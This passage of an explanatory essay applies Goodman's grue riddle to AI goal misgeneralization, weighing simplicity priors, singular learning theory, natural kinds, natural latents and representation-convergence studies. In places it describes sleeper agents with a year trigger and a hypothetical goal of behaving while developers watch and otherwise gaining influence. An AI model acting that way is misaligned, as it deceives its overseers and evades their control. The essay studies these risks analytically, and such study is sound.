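The condition has to cover the features that *h* uses, as well as those that matter in reality. If the learner may use two features, it can still choose the grue rule, which fits all the examples. The theorem then guarantees nothing about the rule after *T*, because the rule depends on the time and the time has changed. Sparsity therefore solves the riddle only if the limit on features is tight enough to exclude the grue rule, or if the learner prefers rules with fewer features among those that fit. The proof does not show that real networks have this preference.

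Aaronson and colleagues also ran a small experiment with census data. They trained a simple statistical model on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on Texans. The data had 711 columns, and a penalty on the model's coefficients controlled how many it used. With about 100 columns, the model was right about 87.5% of the time on new Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 700, it did no worse on Californians, but its accuracy on Texans fell to 77.3%.

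The researchers present this as an association because they did not check whether the theorem's condition held. Their penalty also sets many coefficients to exactly zero, while ordinary weight decay in a model of this kind would only shrink them. The experiment therefore isn't direct evidence that training networks in the usual way produces sparse rules.

### Weighting goals by program length

Another way to measure simplicity is to count the bits in the shortest computer program that produces a hypothesis's predictions. This number is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity, *K*. *Law without law* (Müller, 2019) gives the example of a string of a million zeros, which is long but very easy to describe. An observer can turn *K* into a prior by giving each hypothesis a weight of 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, so each additional bit halves the weight.

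Suppose that "get the coin" takes 200 bits to describe and that a grue-like rival takes the same 200 bits plus a 40-bit clause about what to do when the coin has moved. The intended goal then starts with 2<sup>40</sup> (about a trillion) times the weight of its rival. Both goals fit the training perfectly, so the odds remain about a trillion to one afterwards.

There are many grue-like goals, however, and under the principle of indifference, each one added to the list lowered the intended goal's share. Weighting goals by program length avoids this problem. Each grue-like goal has the form "if the situation is *r*, get the coin; otherwise do *q*". Programs are usually written so that no program is the beginning of another, so the weights of all descriptions of *r* add up to at most 1, as do those of *q*. If it takes 8 bits to write "if" and "otherwise", all the goals of this form together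 have at most 1/256 of the intended goal's weight, however many of them one lists. But this limit applies only to goals that contain the intended goal as a part, which "reach the right-hand end" does not.

The penalty for any one grue-like goal also depends on the length of its clause. A 10-bit clause reduces the goal's weight by a factor of only about 1,000. The rule about the yellow pixel and Anthropic's rule about the year 2024 are both examples of short clauses. No learner can follow this prior exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every hypothesis. Whether neural networks come close to it is an empirical question.

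### What random networks compute

A researcher can study a network's biases before training by setting its parameters at random and looking at what function it computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, 2018) argues that random settings should produce simple functions exponentially more often than complex ones, and reports evidence of this in several kinds of network.

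In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested how this bias affects what networks learn. Their networks took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2<sup>128</sup> (about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>) possible functions. The researchers drew 100 million random parameter settings and recorded the function each produced. They measured a function's complexity by how far a standard method could compress its list of 128 outputs.

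The probability that a random network computed a given function fell roughly by half with each additional bit of the function's complexity, as a 2<sup>−*K*</sup> prior requires. But the number of functions doubles with each additional bit, so the two effects almost cancelled, and a random network was about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. A uniform choice among the functions would nearly always pick a very complex one.

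The team then trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit any such training set. A learner that picked among these at random did no better than chance on the other 64 combinations, while the networks did well if the target function was simple. The team also weakened the bias in some networks by starting them with more widely spread parameters. These networks did much worse on simple targets, although the team estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10<sup>25</sup> times as probable as the average function. Even a preference this large can be too weak, because there are so many complex functions. "Deadly By Default" had doubted that the bias is strong enough to matter. In these small networks it was strong enough to produce good generalization, but only under some settings.

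The result carries over from random networks to trained ones if training picks among the functions that fit the training data in proportion to their prior probability. Mingard and colleagues compared the functions found in 1,000 training runs with those Bayes' theorem predicted from the prior, and the two agreed well.

It is less clear how much this supports the intended goal. The bias helps only when the target is simple, and on very complex targets the strongly and weakly biased networks both did badly. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) adds the premise that functions in the real world are usually simple, which is a claim about the world and not about networks. The formula also gives only an upper bound on how common a function is. It rules out common complex functions but allows rare simple ones, so it does not show which of two functions that differ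 by a short clause is more common. The training and test inputs also came from the same small set, with no change of situation between them. On standard image collections, the researchers found similar patterns but could not carry out the full calculation. They expect that simplicity matters in large language models too, but that much of those models' recent progress comes from other biases.

### Broad and narrow basins

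One can also measure simplicity by how precisely a network's parameters have to be set. If many of them can vary without changing the outputs much, the solution lies in a broad basin. If nearly all need exact values, the basin is narrow. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed *singular learning theory*, which relates the shape of a basin to its probability. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply it to alignment. After *n* examples, the posterior probability of the region around a solution is proportional to *e*<sup>−cost</sup>, where

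cost ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*

Here *L* is the average loss, which measures how badly the solution fits the examples, and λ measures complexity and is lower for broader basins. The logarithm is natural, so the result is in nats, the unit for base-*e* logarithms of probabilities.

Suppose that two solutions fit a million examples equally well, and that λ is 30 for one and 40 for the other. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the simpler solution is favoured by 10 × 13.8 = 138 nats, or odds of about 10<sup>60</sup> to 1. It can remain favoured even if it fits the data slightly worse. If its loss is higher by 0.0001, the penalty is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 nats, which leaves an advantage of 38 nats, or odds of about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 1. With enough data, the penalty exceeds the advantage from simplicity.

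| Examples | Penalty for the worse fit (nats) | Saving from the lower λ (nats) | Which solution wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 115 | the simpler, by 105 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 138 | the simpler, by 38 |
| 1,416,000 | 142 | 142 | neither |
| 2,000,000 | 200 | 145 | the more complex, by 55 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 161 | the more complex, by 839 |

When the losses are equal, the simpler solution's advantage keeps growing with more data, from 10<sup>30</sup> to 1 after a thousand examples to 10<sup>60</sup> to 1 after a million. In the earlier derivation, further training of the same kind could not change the odds between two goals that fit it perfectly, because the derivation compared exact rules that each gave the record the same probability. Here each hypothesis is a whole region of parameter settings, most of which fit slightly imperfectly. Every new example reduces the weight of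 these imperfect settings, and a narrow basin loses a larger share of its weight this way than a broad one.

The formula is an approximation for large *n* and describes ideal Bayesian learning, which is not how people train networks. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues as evidence that training behaves similarly. In that experiment, the networks first moved towards a general solution with a lower estimated λ and later settled on a more complex one that memorized the training problems. This matches the order in the table if we treat more training steps as more data. Reinforcement learning is harder to analyse because an agent's actions affect which situations it meets, so the formula does not apply directly to the coin game.

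### Simple in which language?

Goodman's reply to Carnap, that definitions depend on the words one starts from, applies to programs too. Suppose that in some programming language the hypothesis "all emeralds are green" takes 20 bits and "all emeralds are grue" takes 60. One can define a second language in which 0 means "all emeralds are grue", and 1 followed by any program of the first language means what that program meant in the first. The second language can express everything the first can, with programs at most one bit longer. But "grue" now takes 1 bit and "green" takes 21, so a prior that favoured green by a factor of 2<sup>40</sup> now favours grue by a factor of 2<sup>20</sup>. With more codes of this sort, one could put any finite set of hypotheses in any order of simplicity.

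The *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice of language can affect a hypothesis's simplicity. For any two general-purpose languages, the shortest programs for a hypothesis differ in length by at most a constant *c* bits, whatever the hypothesis. The constant is the length of a program that translates one language into the other. If *c* is a thousand bits, the choice of language hardly changes the length of a billion-bit hypothesis. But it can easily determine which of two hypotheses is simpler when they differ by a 40-bit clause.

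Aaronson uses this theorem to argue that grue matters less and less as learning problems grow. A person who had only the words "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" once and use that from then on. He compares this to a programming language that lacks multiplication but has a built-in function for 17*x* − *y* − *x*<sup>2</sup> + 2*xy*. A sensible programmer would use it to define multiplication and then stop using it directly. But he admits that the choice of words could matter for predicting the colour of emeralds. Choosing between "get the coin" and a grue-like rival is a similar problem, since the two differ by a single clause.

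Trained networks allow a more direct reply. Goodman's imaginary speakers could have grown up with either vocabulary, but a network has a particular architecture and training method, and these determine which functions it learns easily. When Mingard and colleagues sampled random networks, they could see which functions came up most often without first deciding what counts as simple. A grue speaker who repeated the experiment would count the same frequencies. The researchers found that an ordinary compression method roughly predicted those frequencies, and they could alter the bias towards simple functions by changing the network's settings.

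The sparsity theorem shows how much depends on this reply. One could replace the feature "is an emerald" with a feature that means "is an emerald" before *T* and "is a sapphire" afterwards. The grue rule would then use one feature, and the green rule would use two. Aaronson and colleagues recognize that the choice of features can be arbitrary, and they extend their theorem to rules that depend on a few directions in the space of inputs, however one rotates the axes. But the extension does not cover Goodman's redefinition, which is a switch at a certain time rather than a rotation. They exclude the redefinition by assuming that the world reaches a learner through distinguished features, such as sight and sound. That assumption is reasonable for a camera, which responds to green light in the same way before and after *T*.

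So simplicity still has a meaning for a given network despite the objection, but researchers have to discover the network's "language", which may differ from ours, as Buckner's panda example suggests. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Learning Theory* lists some of the things that shape a network's preferences, including the architecture, the training method, the order of the training material and the way the system divides text into pieces. The agenda treats it as an open problem which of these choices tilt a system most strongly towards helpful or deceptive behaviour. A further question is whether a preference built in this way is evidence about the goal.

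### When the proxy is the simpler goal

Even if the network's measure of simplicity is much like ours, it may favour the wrong goal. In the coin game, "reach the right-hand end" is as sparse as "get the coin", because each depends on only one position, that of the right-hand wall or that of the coin. Moving the coin puts the two positions in a new combination, so the condition of the sparsity theorem fails. The theorem therefore protects against the agent that runs back to the start, provided the learner's limit excludes it, but not against the agent that runs past the coin.

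Mingard and colleagues found that the function a strongly biased network learned most often was typically simpler than the target. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that this is a reason to distrust simple solutions to hard problems. Evolution took millions of years to solve the problems that interest machine-learning researchers, so a simple solution that seems to work probably relies on a shortcut, a superficial feature that is reliable only in the training material. The paper proposes a practical test, which is to train a low-capacity network on the data. If the network does well on a problem that ought to be hard, the data probably contain a shortcut.

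Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make the corresponding argument about human values. To act on these values, a system may have to represent many exceptions, edge cases and fine moral distinctions. A rough rule that agrees with the values in nearly every training example could be much simpler. The researchers imagine developers who write thousands of pages of specifications that together describe exactly one way of behaving. Even then, training could produce a simpler rule that fits the specifications slightly less well.

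The table above shows how this could happen if the simpler solution is a proxy and the more complex one is the intended goal. An extra loss of 0.0001 could arise if the proxy conflicts with the intended goal in 20 of a million examples and each conflict adds about 5 nats. A conflict adds that much if the system gives the right answer a probability of 0.7% when it should be nearly certain. These 20 examples are evidence against the proxy, but they add only 100 nats to its loss, which is less than its 138-nat advantage from simplicity. If the two goals conflicted in 2% of the examples, the proxy's extra loss would be 100,000 nats, far more than that advantage. The arithmetic applies only loosely to the coin game, but this would fit Davis's observation that moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the episodes was enough to correct the agent.

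On this account, the remedy is more examples of the rare cases, though designers cannot easily list these in advance. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that developers often compress finished networks to run on phones or robots, which trades accuracy for lower complexity and may push a system further towards the simpler rule. They also worry about simple, true patterns that nobody wants a system to act on. For example, a very capable system might learn that people make comparatively poor decisions and then work around them without openly disobeying.

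This argument establishes only a possibility. The values of 30 and 40 for λ are made up, and nobody in the exchange measures the complexity of "act on human values" or of a proxy for it. Researchers can estimate λ for a network they have trained, but to compare goals this way, they would first need to find out which goal the network had learned.

### Goals made from learned concepts

A system may not have to build the intended goal from scratch, although the argument also assumes that it does. As Aaronson's remark about defining "green" once suggests, even a long definition has to be learned only once. The system may already have learned it for another purpose. For instance, a language model that predicts what people write has to represent a good deal about what people want.

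Suppose a full description of what users want takes a million bits and a crude proxy takes a thousand. If the system had to build its goal from nothing, the 2<sup>−*K*</sup> prior would effectively rule out the intended goal. But if the system already has both concepts, specifying its goal only requires picking one of them. Picking the intended goal might take 12 bits and picking the proxy 10, so the prior would favour the proxy by a factor of 4. Ordinary training examples could easily outweigh that, as long as some of them distinguish the two.

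This makes the intended goal simpler to specify, but it does the same for rival goals. A system that has the concept of what users want probably also has the concepts of what they will approve of and what its trainers will reward, and it could pick any of these as its goal about as easily. The extra clauses of grue-like goals become shorter as well. "Unless the year is 2024" is a long condition for a system that has to define a year, but a system that already represents the date might need only 8 bits for it. The clause would then reduce the goal's weight by a factor of 256, compared with a trillion for the 40-bit clause in the coin game.

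## The view that the intended goal is a natural kind

If a system builds its goal from concepts it already has, the goal depends on which concepts those are. One reason to expect "green" and "coin" rather than "grue" is that ordinary concepts describe real divisions in the world, which any good learner should discover. Philosophers call a category that matches such a division a *natural kind*. Gold is a standard example. Pieces of gold share a density, a melting point and many other properties because they consist of the same sort of atom, while the objects in a kitchen drawer may have little in common besides their location. On this view, "green" is projectible because green things really are alike, and designers can expect training to favour the intended goal if that goal is natural in the same sense.

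### Similarity, evolution and natural properties

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave this answer to Goodman in his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969). He held that projectible predicates pick out kinds, and that people recognize kinds through a partly inborn sense of similarity. A child who learns "yellow" from a few examples must already find yellow things alike. As Buckner recounts, Quine thought this sense of similarity evolved because recognizing green things, unlike recognizing grue things, helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

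The explanation has a gap, because natural selection could act only on past cases. Before *t*, an ancestor who sorted fruit by "grue" would have picked the same fruit as one who sorted by "green", and would have left as many children. A sense of colour that switched at *t* would have needed some kind of inner clock, which makes it less likely to evolve, but that is an argument from simplicity. Buckner, however, describes Quine's argument as a pragmatic reason to trust our inclinations, which later science may correct. Quine was not trying to prove that the future will fit our sense of similarity.

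David Lewis, another American philosopher, explained the difference by facts about the world instead of facts about our ancestors. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he accepted that the things in any collection, however mixed, share some property in a loose sense of the word. But few properties are *natural*, meaning that the things that share them really resemble one another. The most natural are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and the longer another property's definition in terms of these, the less natural it is. On this account, "grue" is less natural than "green". The argument from simplicity needed a language in which to measure the length of definitions, and Lewis's account supplies one. But no observation before *t* could show a community of grue speakers that they had started from the wrong words. Lewis's main argument for natural properties was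 that they help to solve many philosophical problems.

One of those problems is how to work out what somebody believes and wants. A person's behaviour is consistent with many bizarre combinations of beliefs and desires, as well as with the sensible one. Lewis held that, other things being equal, the correct interpretation is the one with the more natural content. An observer of the coin game who followed this rule would attribute to the agent the goal "get the coin" rather than the goal of running back to the start whenever the coin has moved. But the rule does not help the observer choose between "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end", and no rule of interpretation changes what the agent will do in the next level.

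### Convex regions and measurement

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed a more exact test in 1990. He represented things as points in a *conceptual space*, whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, size and time. A property is a region of this space, and it is natural if the region is *convex*, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points.

Suppose that *t* is the start of 2030. A green stone examined in 2020, with a wavelength of 530 nanometres, is grue, and so is a blue stone examined in 2031, with a wavelength of 470. The line between them passes through a stone examined in 2029 with a wavelength of about 481 nanometres. That stone is blue and was examined before *t*, so it isn't grue. The grue region is therefore not convex, while the green region is. A grue speaker could reply that the region becomes convex if we replace the hue dimension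 with one that runs from grue to bleen, so the test needs some reason to prefer our dimensions.

Scorzato finds that reason in measurement. A single direct measurement gives a central value and a convex range of error around it. A thermometer can show 20 ± 1 degrees, but it makes no sense for one reading to be "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Suppose someone measures an emerald's colour at about time *t*, with a small error in both colour and date. The result is one compact range in terms of green and blue, but it splits in two in terms of grue and bleen, because the stone is grue if the measurement came just before *t* and bleen if it came just after.

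A grue speaker might claim to have an instrument that measures grue directly. The instrument could avoid split ranges only by reporting wider ones, and so losing accuracy, or by responding to some new physical quantity, which the speaker's theory would then have to include. Grue would also be harder to identify in practice long after *t*, because telling whether an old emerald is grue requires a record of when it was first examined, while anyone can see that it is green.

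Scorzato doesn't think convexity solves the riddle by itself. Requiring it would exclude good theories, since physics relies on quantities that nobody can measure directly, such as the wave function of a quark. It would also admit bad ones, such as a crude general law followed by a long list of exceptions, each stated in natural terms. He instead uses measurement to define simplicity. Like Kolmogorov complexity, his measure is the length of a theory's shortest formulation, but it counts only formulations that are logically equivalent and predict the same measurements with the same precision. This prevents anyone from making a chosen theory short by inventing a language for it, because nobody can generally measure the invented quantities directly with the required precision.

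Scorzato doesn't prove that concise theories are more likely to be true of unobserved cases. He adopts conciseness as a working assumption because it matches the choices on which scientists broadly agree, and he considers any further justification a return to Hume's problem. That may be a fair answer to Goodman, who asked which hypotheses people project. But a designer wants to know which goal a network has learned, and scientists' preferences among theories don't settle that. The argument from blurred dates is also weaker for some AI systems. Anthropic's sleeper agents, for example, read the year as text, so they have no error range around *t* that could split.

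### Why different learners might form the same concepts

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has developed a version of the view for learning systems, called the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. It predicts that many different kinds of learner will come to use the same high-level concepts, because those concepts reflect how the world is organized. The main reason, given in his essay *Alignment By Default*, is that most details of a thing matter only close to it, and a natural abstraction summarizes the information that is relevant far away. To predict what a garden will look like next spring, it helps to know that it contains an oak, but the present position of each leaf hardly matters. A simulation that tracked every particle would not need the concept of an oak. Real systems have nowhere near the capacity for that, so those that predict well should end up using such summaries.

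Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a mathematical result about when two learners' concepts correspond. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. Each explains the connection between the parts with a *latent variable*, a quantity that belongs to the learner's model and not to the observations. Alice's latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

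- **Mediation:** *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are independent given Λ, so P(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = P(*X*<sub>1</sub> | Λ) × P(*X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either part is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) for some functions *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>.

Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately. Let *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> be the exact states of two well-separated portions of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Redundancy holds because we can work out the temperature from either portion. Mediation holds because, once we know the temperature, knowing how the molecules move in one portion doesn't help us predict how they move in the other.

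The theorem guarantees that Alice's natural latent is a function of any latent variable Bob uses, provided that Bob's also satisfies mediation. To satisfy mediation, Bob's variable must carry all the information that the two parts share. Alice's can be worked out from either part alone, so it consists of shared information, and Bob's variable must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use *X*<sub>1</sub> or *X*<sub>2</sub> itself as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if each part alone determines her variable.

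The guarantee still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They toss it 1,000 times, note whether heads or tails came up more often, and toss it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for the result of a single fair toss. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

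None of this shows that natural latents exist in a given case, and often they don't. It also doesn't show that Bob thinks in terms of Alice's variable, because his own may contain much more. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, but do not prove, that learners with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, since these are the smallest variables that satisfy mediation.

The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions matters even more for the riddle. Suppose Alice projects "green" and Bob projects "grue". If the observations include an emerald first examined after *t*, their predictions differ and the theorem doesn't apply. If the observations all come from before *t*, the theorem applies but implies nothing about later emeralds.

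The coin game has a similar problem. Let *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> be two views of the same training level, and suppose that the levels vary in length. The coin is always at the right-hand end, so the position of either determines the position of the other. If the coin's position is a natural latent over these views, so is the position of the right-hand end, and the theorem treats the two as the same concept. A learner can tell them apart only if it has seen coins elsewhere.

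### Whether separately trained networks agree

Researchers can also test the hypothesis experimentally. Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, which we can picture as a point in a space. Two networks' spaces aren't directly comparable, but researchers can check whether inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, reported that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances they assign between inputs become more alike. They proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and named the idea after Plato's theory of ideal forms. Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network placed nearest to it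 and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both lists. A typical vision network and language model share 13.5% of their nearest neighbors, compared with about 1% for two unrelated networks by chance.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later examined this agreement in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and found that some measures of similarity rise with a network's size even when there is no real similarity. On these measures, networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers look more alike by chance. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report only the best match, which raises the score by chance too. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pictures so that they no longer matched the captions, and counting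 only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and checked how closely each measure followed the language models' ability.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with ability, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | The overall pattern of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | How well one set of points fits over the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
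| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which inputs are closest to which | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which things are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall layout.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the agreement about neighbours is very strong. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest match to a car may be the only other car. In a collection of millions, a vision network can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in vision networks and those in language models fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 35% to 62% in the larger collections. The overlap between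 vision and language held steady only when the researchers let each neighbourhood grow to 1% of the collection, or 150,000 pictures out of 15 million.

Agreement between vision and language improved with longer captions only up to 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all the distances, it remained at 51–58% of the level between two vision networks. The newest language models also did not continue the original upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

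You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, dispute Gröger and colleagues' conclusion. They linked all the inputs by the shortest possible set of connections and counted how many links two networks had in common. This measure also rose with capability after correction, so the agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods. The agreement weakened as they required the lengths of the links to match more closely. Distances therefore agree poorly in all three critiques, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the idealized theory behind the original hypothesis implies that they should agree. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers do not agree on what the representations are supposed to be converging to.

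These results are encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis as it applies to broad categories, since networks that learned from pictures and networks that learned from text both separate cars from dogs. They are weaker evidence about the fine distinctions that separate an intended goal from a close proxy. The measures are also indirect, since two networks could both have the concept of a coin and still place different things near it. The networks may also share categories because they picked up people's way of dividing the world from overlapping material on the internet. Nearly all this work concerns networks that classify or predict pictures, text and video. Researchers have hardly tested the hypothesis on models that predict the results of actions, according to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), although an agent with a goal depends on such predictions.

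### Features that networks share and people do not

Networks can also converge on features that people don't perceive. Buckner discusses how pictures altered to fool one network often lead others to the same wrong label, even networks with a different design and different training data. Different networks seem to learn these imperceptible features because they are useful. In a 2019 study, Ilyas and colleagues removed them from the training pictures, and the resulting networks were harder to fool but also less accurate on ordinary pictures.

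This weakens the step from "natural" to "ours". Quine's evolutionary argument gives people a reason to trust the similarities they notice, but no reason to think the ones they miss are unprojectible. Quine expected mature sciences to gradually replace our inborn sense of similarity. Buckner suggests this may already be happening in the study of proteins, the long molecules whose folded shapes determine what they do. In its first competition, the network AlphaFold beat the best existing models on 40 of 43 test proteins, possibly by using patterns spread across the whole molecule that no person could take in. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see real, bright contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us.

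Buckner also warns against assuming that every useful feature is a real property of the object. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light was coming from, but it is partly a product of the lens. Networks may rely on similar *artifacts*, features that help prediction but arise from the way the network processes its input. To tell artifacts from real properties, he proposes checking whether methods that work differently find the same feature, and whether changing the feature changes anything else. The features that fool many networks do fairly well on the first test, although those networks share much of their design. The gap between people and networks may also be narrower than the examples suggest. In experiments by Zhou and Firestone, people shown meaningless-looking images guessed well above chance which labels a network had given the images.

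### Whether the intended goal is one of the natural concepts

This view favours the intended goal only if the world contains natural concepts, the system represents them, and the intended goal is more natural than its rivals. "Get the coin" does well on the first two conditions. A coin is a compact object with a stable shape, and an observer can tell where it is from many separate glimpses. A network trained on varied pictures would very probably learn to recognize one, although an agent that had only ever seen coins beside the right-hand wall might not represent the coin and the wall separately.

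The view does less well against natural proxies for the coin. The right-hand end of a level is as definite a thing as a coin, and so is a score displayed on the screen. Naturalness, like simplicity, therefore gives no reason to prefer the coin to either.

For more ambitious goals, the proxy may be more natural than the intended goal. Suppose that designers want an assistant to do what its user would endorse after careful thought. The proxy is what the user actually approves of, and a learner could recover it from several separate sources, such as ratings, messages and repeat requests, much as the redundancy condition requires. There may be no such sources for what the user *would* endorse, which depends on which facts the user would learn and in what order. Two reasonable ways of filling in those details could give different answers.

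Wentworth distinguishes human values from the things people value. He thinks it highly likely that the things people value, such as trees or friends, are natural abstractions, but he has remained agnostic about whether the values themselves are. A system could then understand everything that matters to people without having a natural concept of how they weigh one thing against another.

Natural concepts can also combine into a grue-like goal. Whether developers are watching is a real feature of a system's situation, with many signs and wide consequences, so a capable system may well have a concept of it. "Do what the user wants while the developers are watching, and otherwise gain influence" joins concepts that could each be natural. Scorzato had to add a conciseness requirement to exclude laws patched together from natural parts, but one short exception adds little to a goal's length.

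## The view that human data teaches systems our own concepts

Goodman explained the difference between "green" and "grue" by entrenchment, people's long record of projecting "green" and not "grue", rather than by simplicity or natural kinds. If he is right, a system could learn the difference from human predictions, and the text used to train language models contains an enormous number of them.

### Goodman's rule

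Goodman first narrows down the hypotheses. A hypothesis is *supported* if some examined case fits it, *violated* if some examined case contradicts it, and *exhausted* if no cases remain to be examined. Projecting a hypothesis means adopting it while it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted.

Two hypotheses can both meet these three conditions and still conflict about unexamined cases. In a version of the theory that Goodman published with Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler in 1970, the better entrenched hypothesis overrides the other, unless it also conflicts with a third hypothesis that is even better entrenched. A hypothesis is projectible if it meets the conditions and every conflicting hypothesis that also meets them is overridden. If two hypotheses conflict and neither is overridden, neither is projectible.

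The gemologist's thousand emeralds, all examined before *t*, give the following result.

| Condition | "All emeralds are green" | "All emeralds are grue" |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Yes, by 1,000 emeralds | Yes, by the same 1,000 |
| Unviolated | Yes | Yes |
| Unexhausted | Yes | Yes |
| Past projections of the colour word | Very many | Almost none |

The hypotheses conflict about emeralds first examined after *t*. Both are about emeralds, so the comparison depends on the colour words. It favours "green" because Goodman counts the predictions people made, and the people who expected the next emerald to be green did not expect it to be grue. It makes no difference that "grue" was equally true of everything people called green before *t*.

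Under Goodman's rule, we can reject the hypothesis that the agent in the coin game will run back to the start whenever the coin has moved. But "coin" and "right-hand end" are both ordinary expressions with long records of use, so neither "it goes to the coin" nor "it goes to the right-hand end" overrides the other. An observer who followed Goodman would project neither until someone moved the coin. That seems sensible, but it doesn't favor the intended goal over a natural proxy.

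Goodman's rule allows science to adopt new terms. It blocks a new predicate only when it conflicts with a better entrenched one, and a new predicate can also inherit entrenchment from a related one. Suppose we have a stack of bags of marbles. Nobody has ever made a prediction about "marbles in bag 37", but people have made many about bags of things. "Bag in this stack" applies to whole collections of marbles, including the one in bag 37, so Goodman calls it a *parent* of the new predicate, which inherits some of its entrenchment.

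Suppose someone empties several other bags and finds that each contains marbles of only one colour. "Every bag in the stack is uniform in colour" is an *overhypothesis* of "all the marbles in bag 37 are black". It is a general claim about which kind of regularity holds in the stack, and it makes a single black marble from bag 37 strong evidence about the rest of the marbles in that bag. The same idea helps with Goodman's earlier examples, because samples of the same metal have generally been alike in whether they conduct electricity, while men in the same room have not generally been alike in birth order.

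### Learning which regularities to expect

*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) shows how a learner can acquire some overhypotheses from the same data it uses to learn about particular bags of marbles, even if it needs overhypotheses to learn anything. The model has three levels. The lowest describes the mix of colours in each bag. The middle level describes the stack of bags by β, the average share of black marbles, and α, which is low if each bag is nearly all one colour and high if every bag has about the same mix as the whole stack. The top level, which the researchers fix in advance, specifies which values of α and β are plausible before the learner sees any data.

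For given values of α and β, if the first marble from a new bag is black, the expected share of black marbles in that bag is

(1 + αβ) / (1 + α)

| Earlier bags | α | β | Expected share after one black marble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a learner that cannot change α and β | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 20 uniform bags, half of them black | about 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 20 mixed bags, from 10% to 40% black | about 14 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

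Kemp and colleagues report the first two predictions. The third prediction and the last two values of α are rough calculations from the formula and the variation between bags. The same black marble supports very different conclusions depending on what the learner knows about other bags. People reason similarly. In a 1983 study by Nisbett and colleagues, participants imagined meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of an unfamiliar tribe. They concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but gave a much lower estimate for obesity, often explaining that members of a tribe share a skin colour but differ in weight.

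Young children can acquire an overhypothesis from very few examples. In a 2002 experiment, Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds names for four new kinds of object over eight weeks. For each kind, they used two objects with the same shape but different sizes, textures and colours. They then showed the children an object of a fifth kind and asked them to pick another of that kind from three objects, each of which matched it in only one respect. The children chose the object with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% of the time when the experiment was repeated, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Children that age don't usually show this preference.

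The model also predicts which examples best teach an overhypothesis. A learner who sees 64 marbles, 32 from each of two uniform bags, learns a lot about those bags but little about bags in general. The best choice is to show two marbles from each of 32 bags. Showing one marble from each of 64 bags teaches nothing about uniformity, because the learner has no second marble from any bag to compare. So variety matters more than repetition, as long as each case contains enough to show the pattern.

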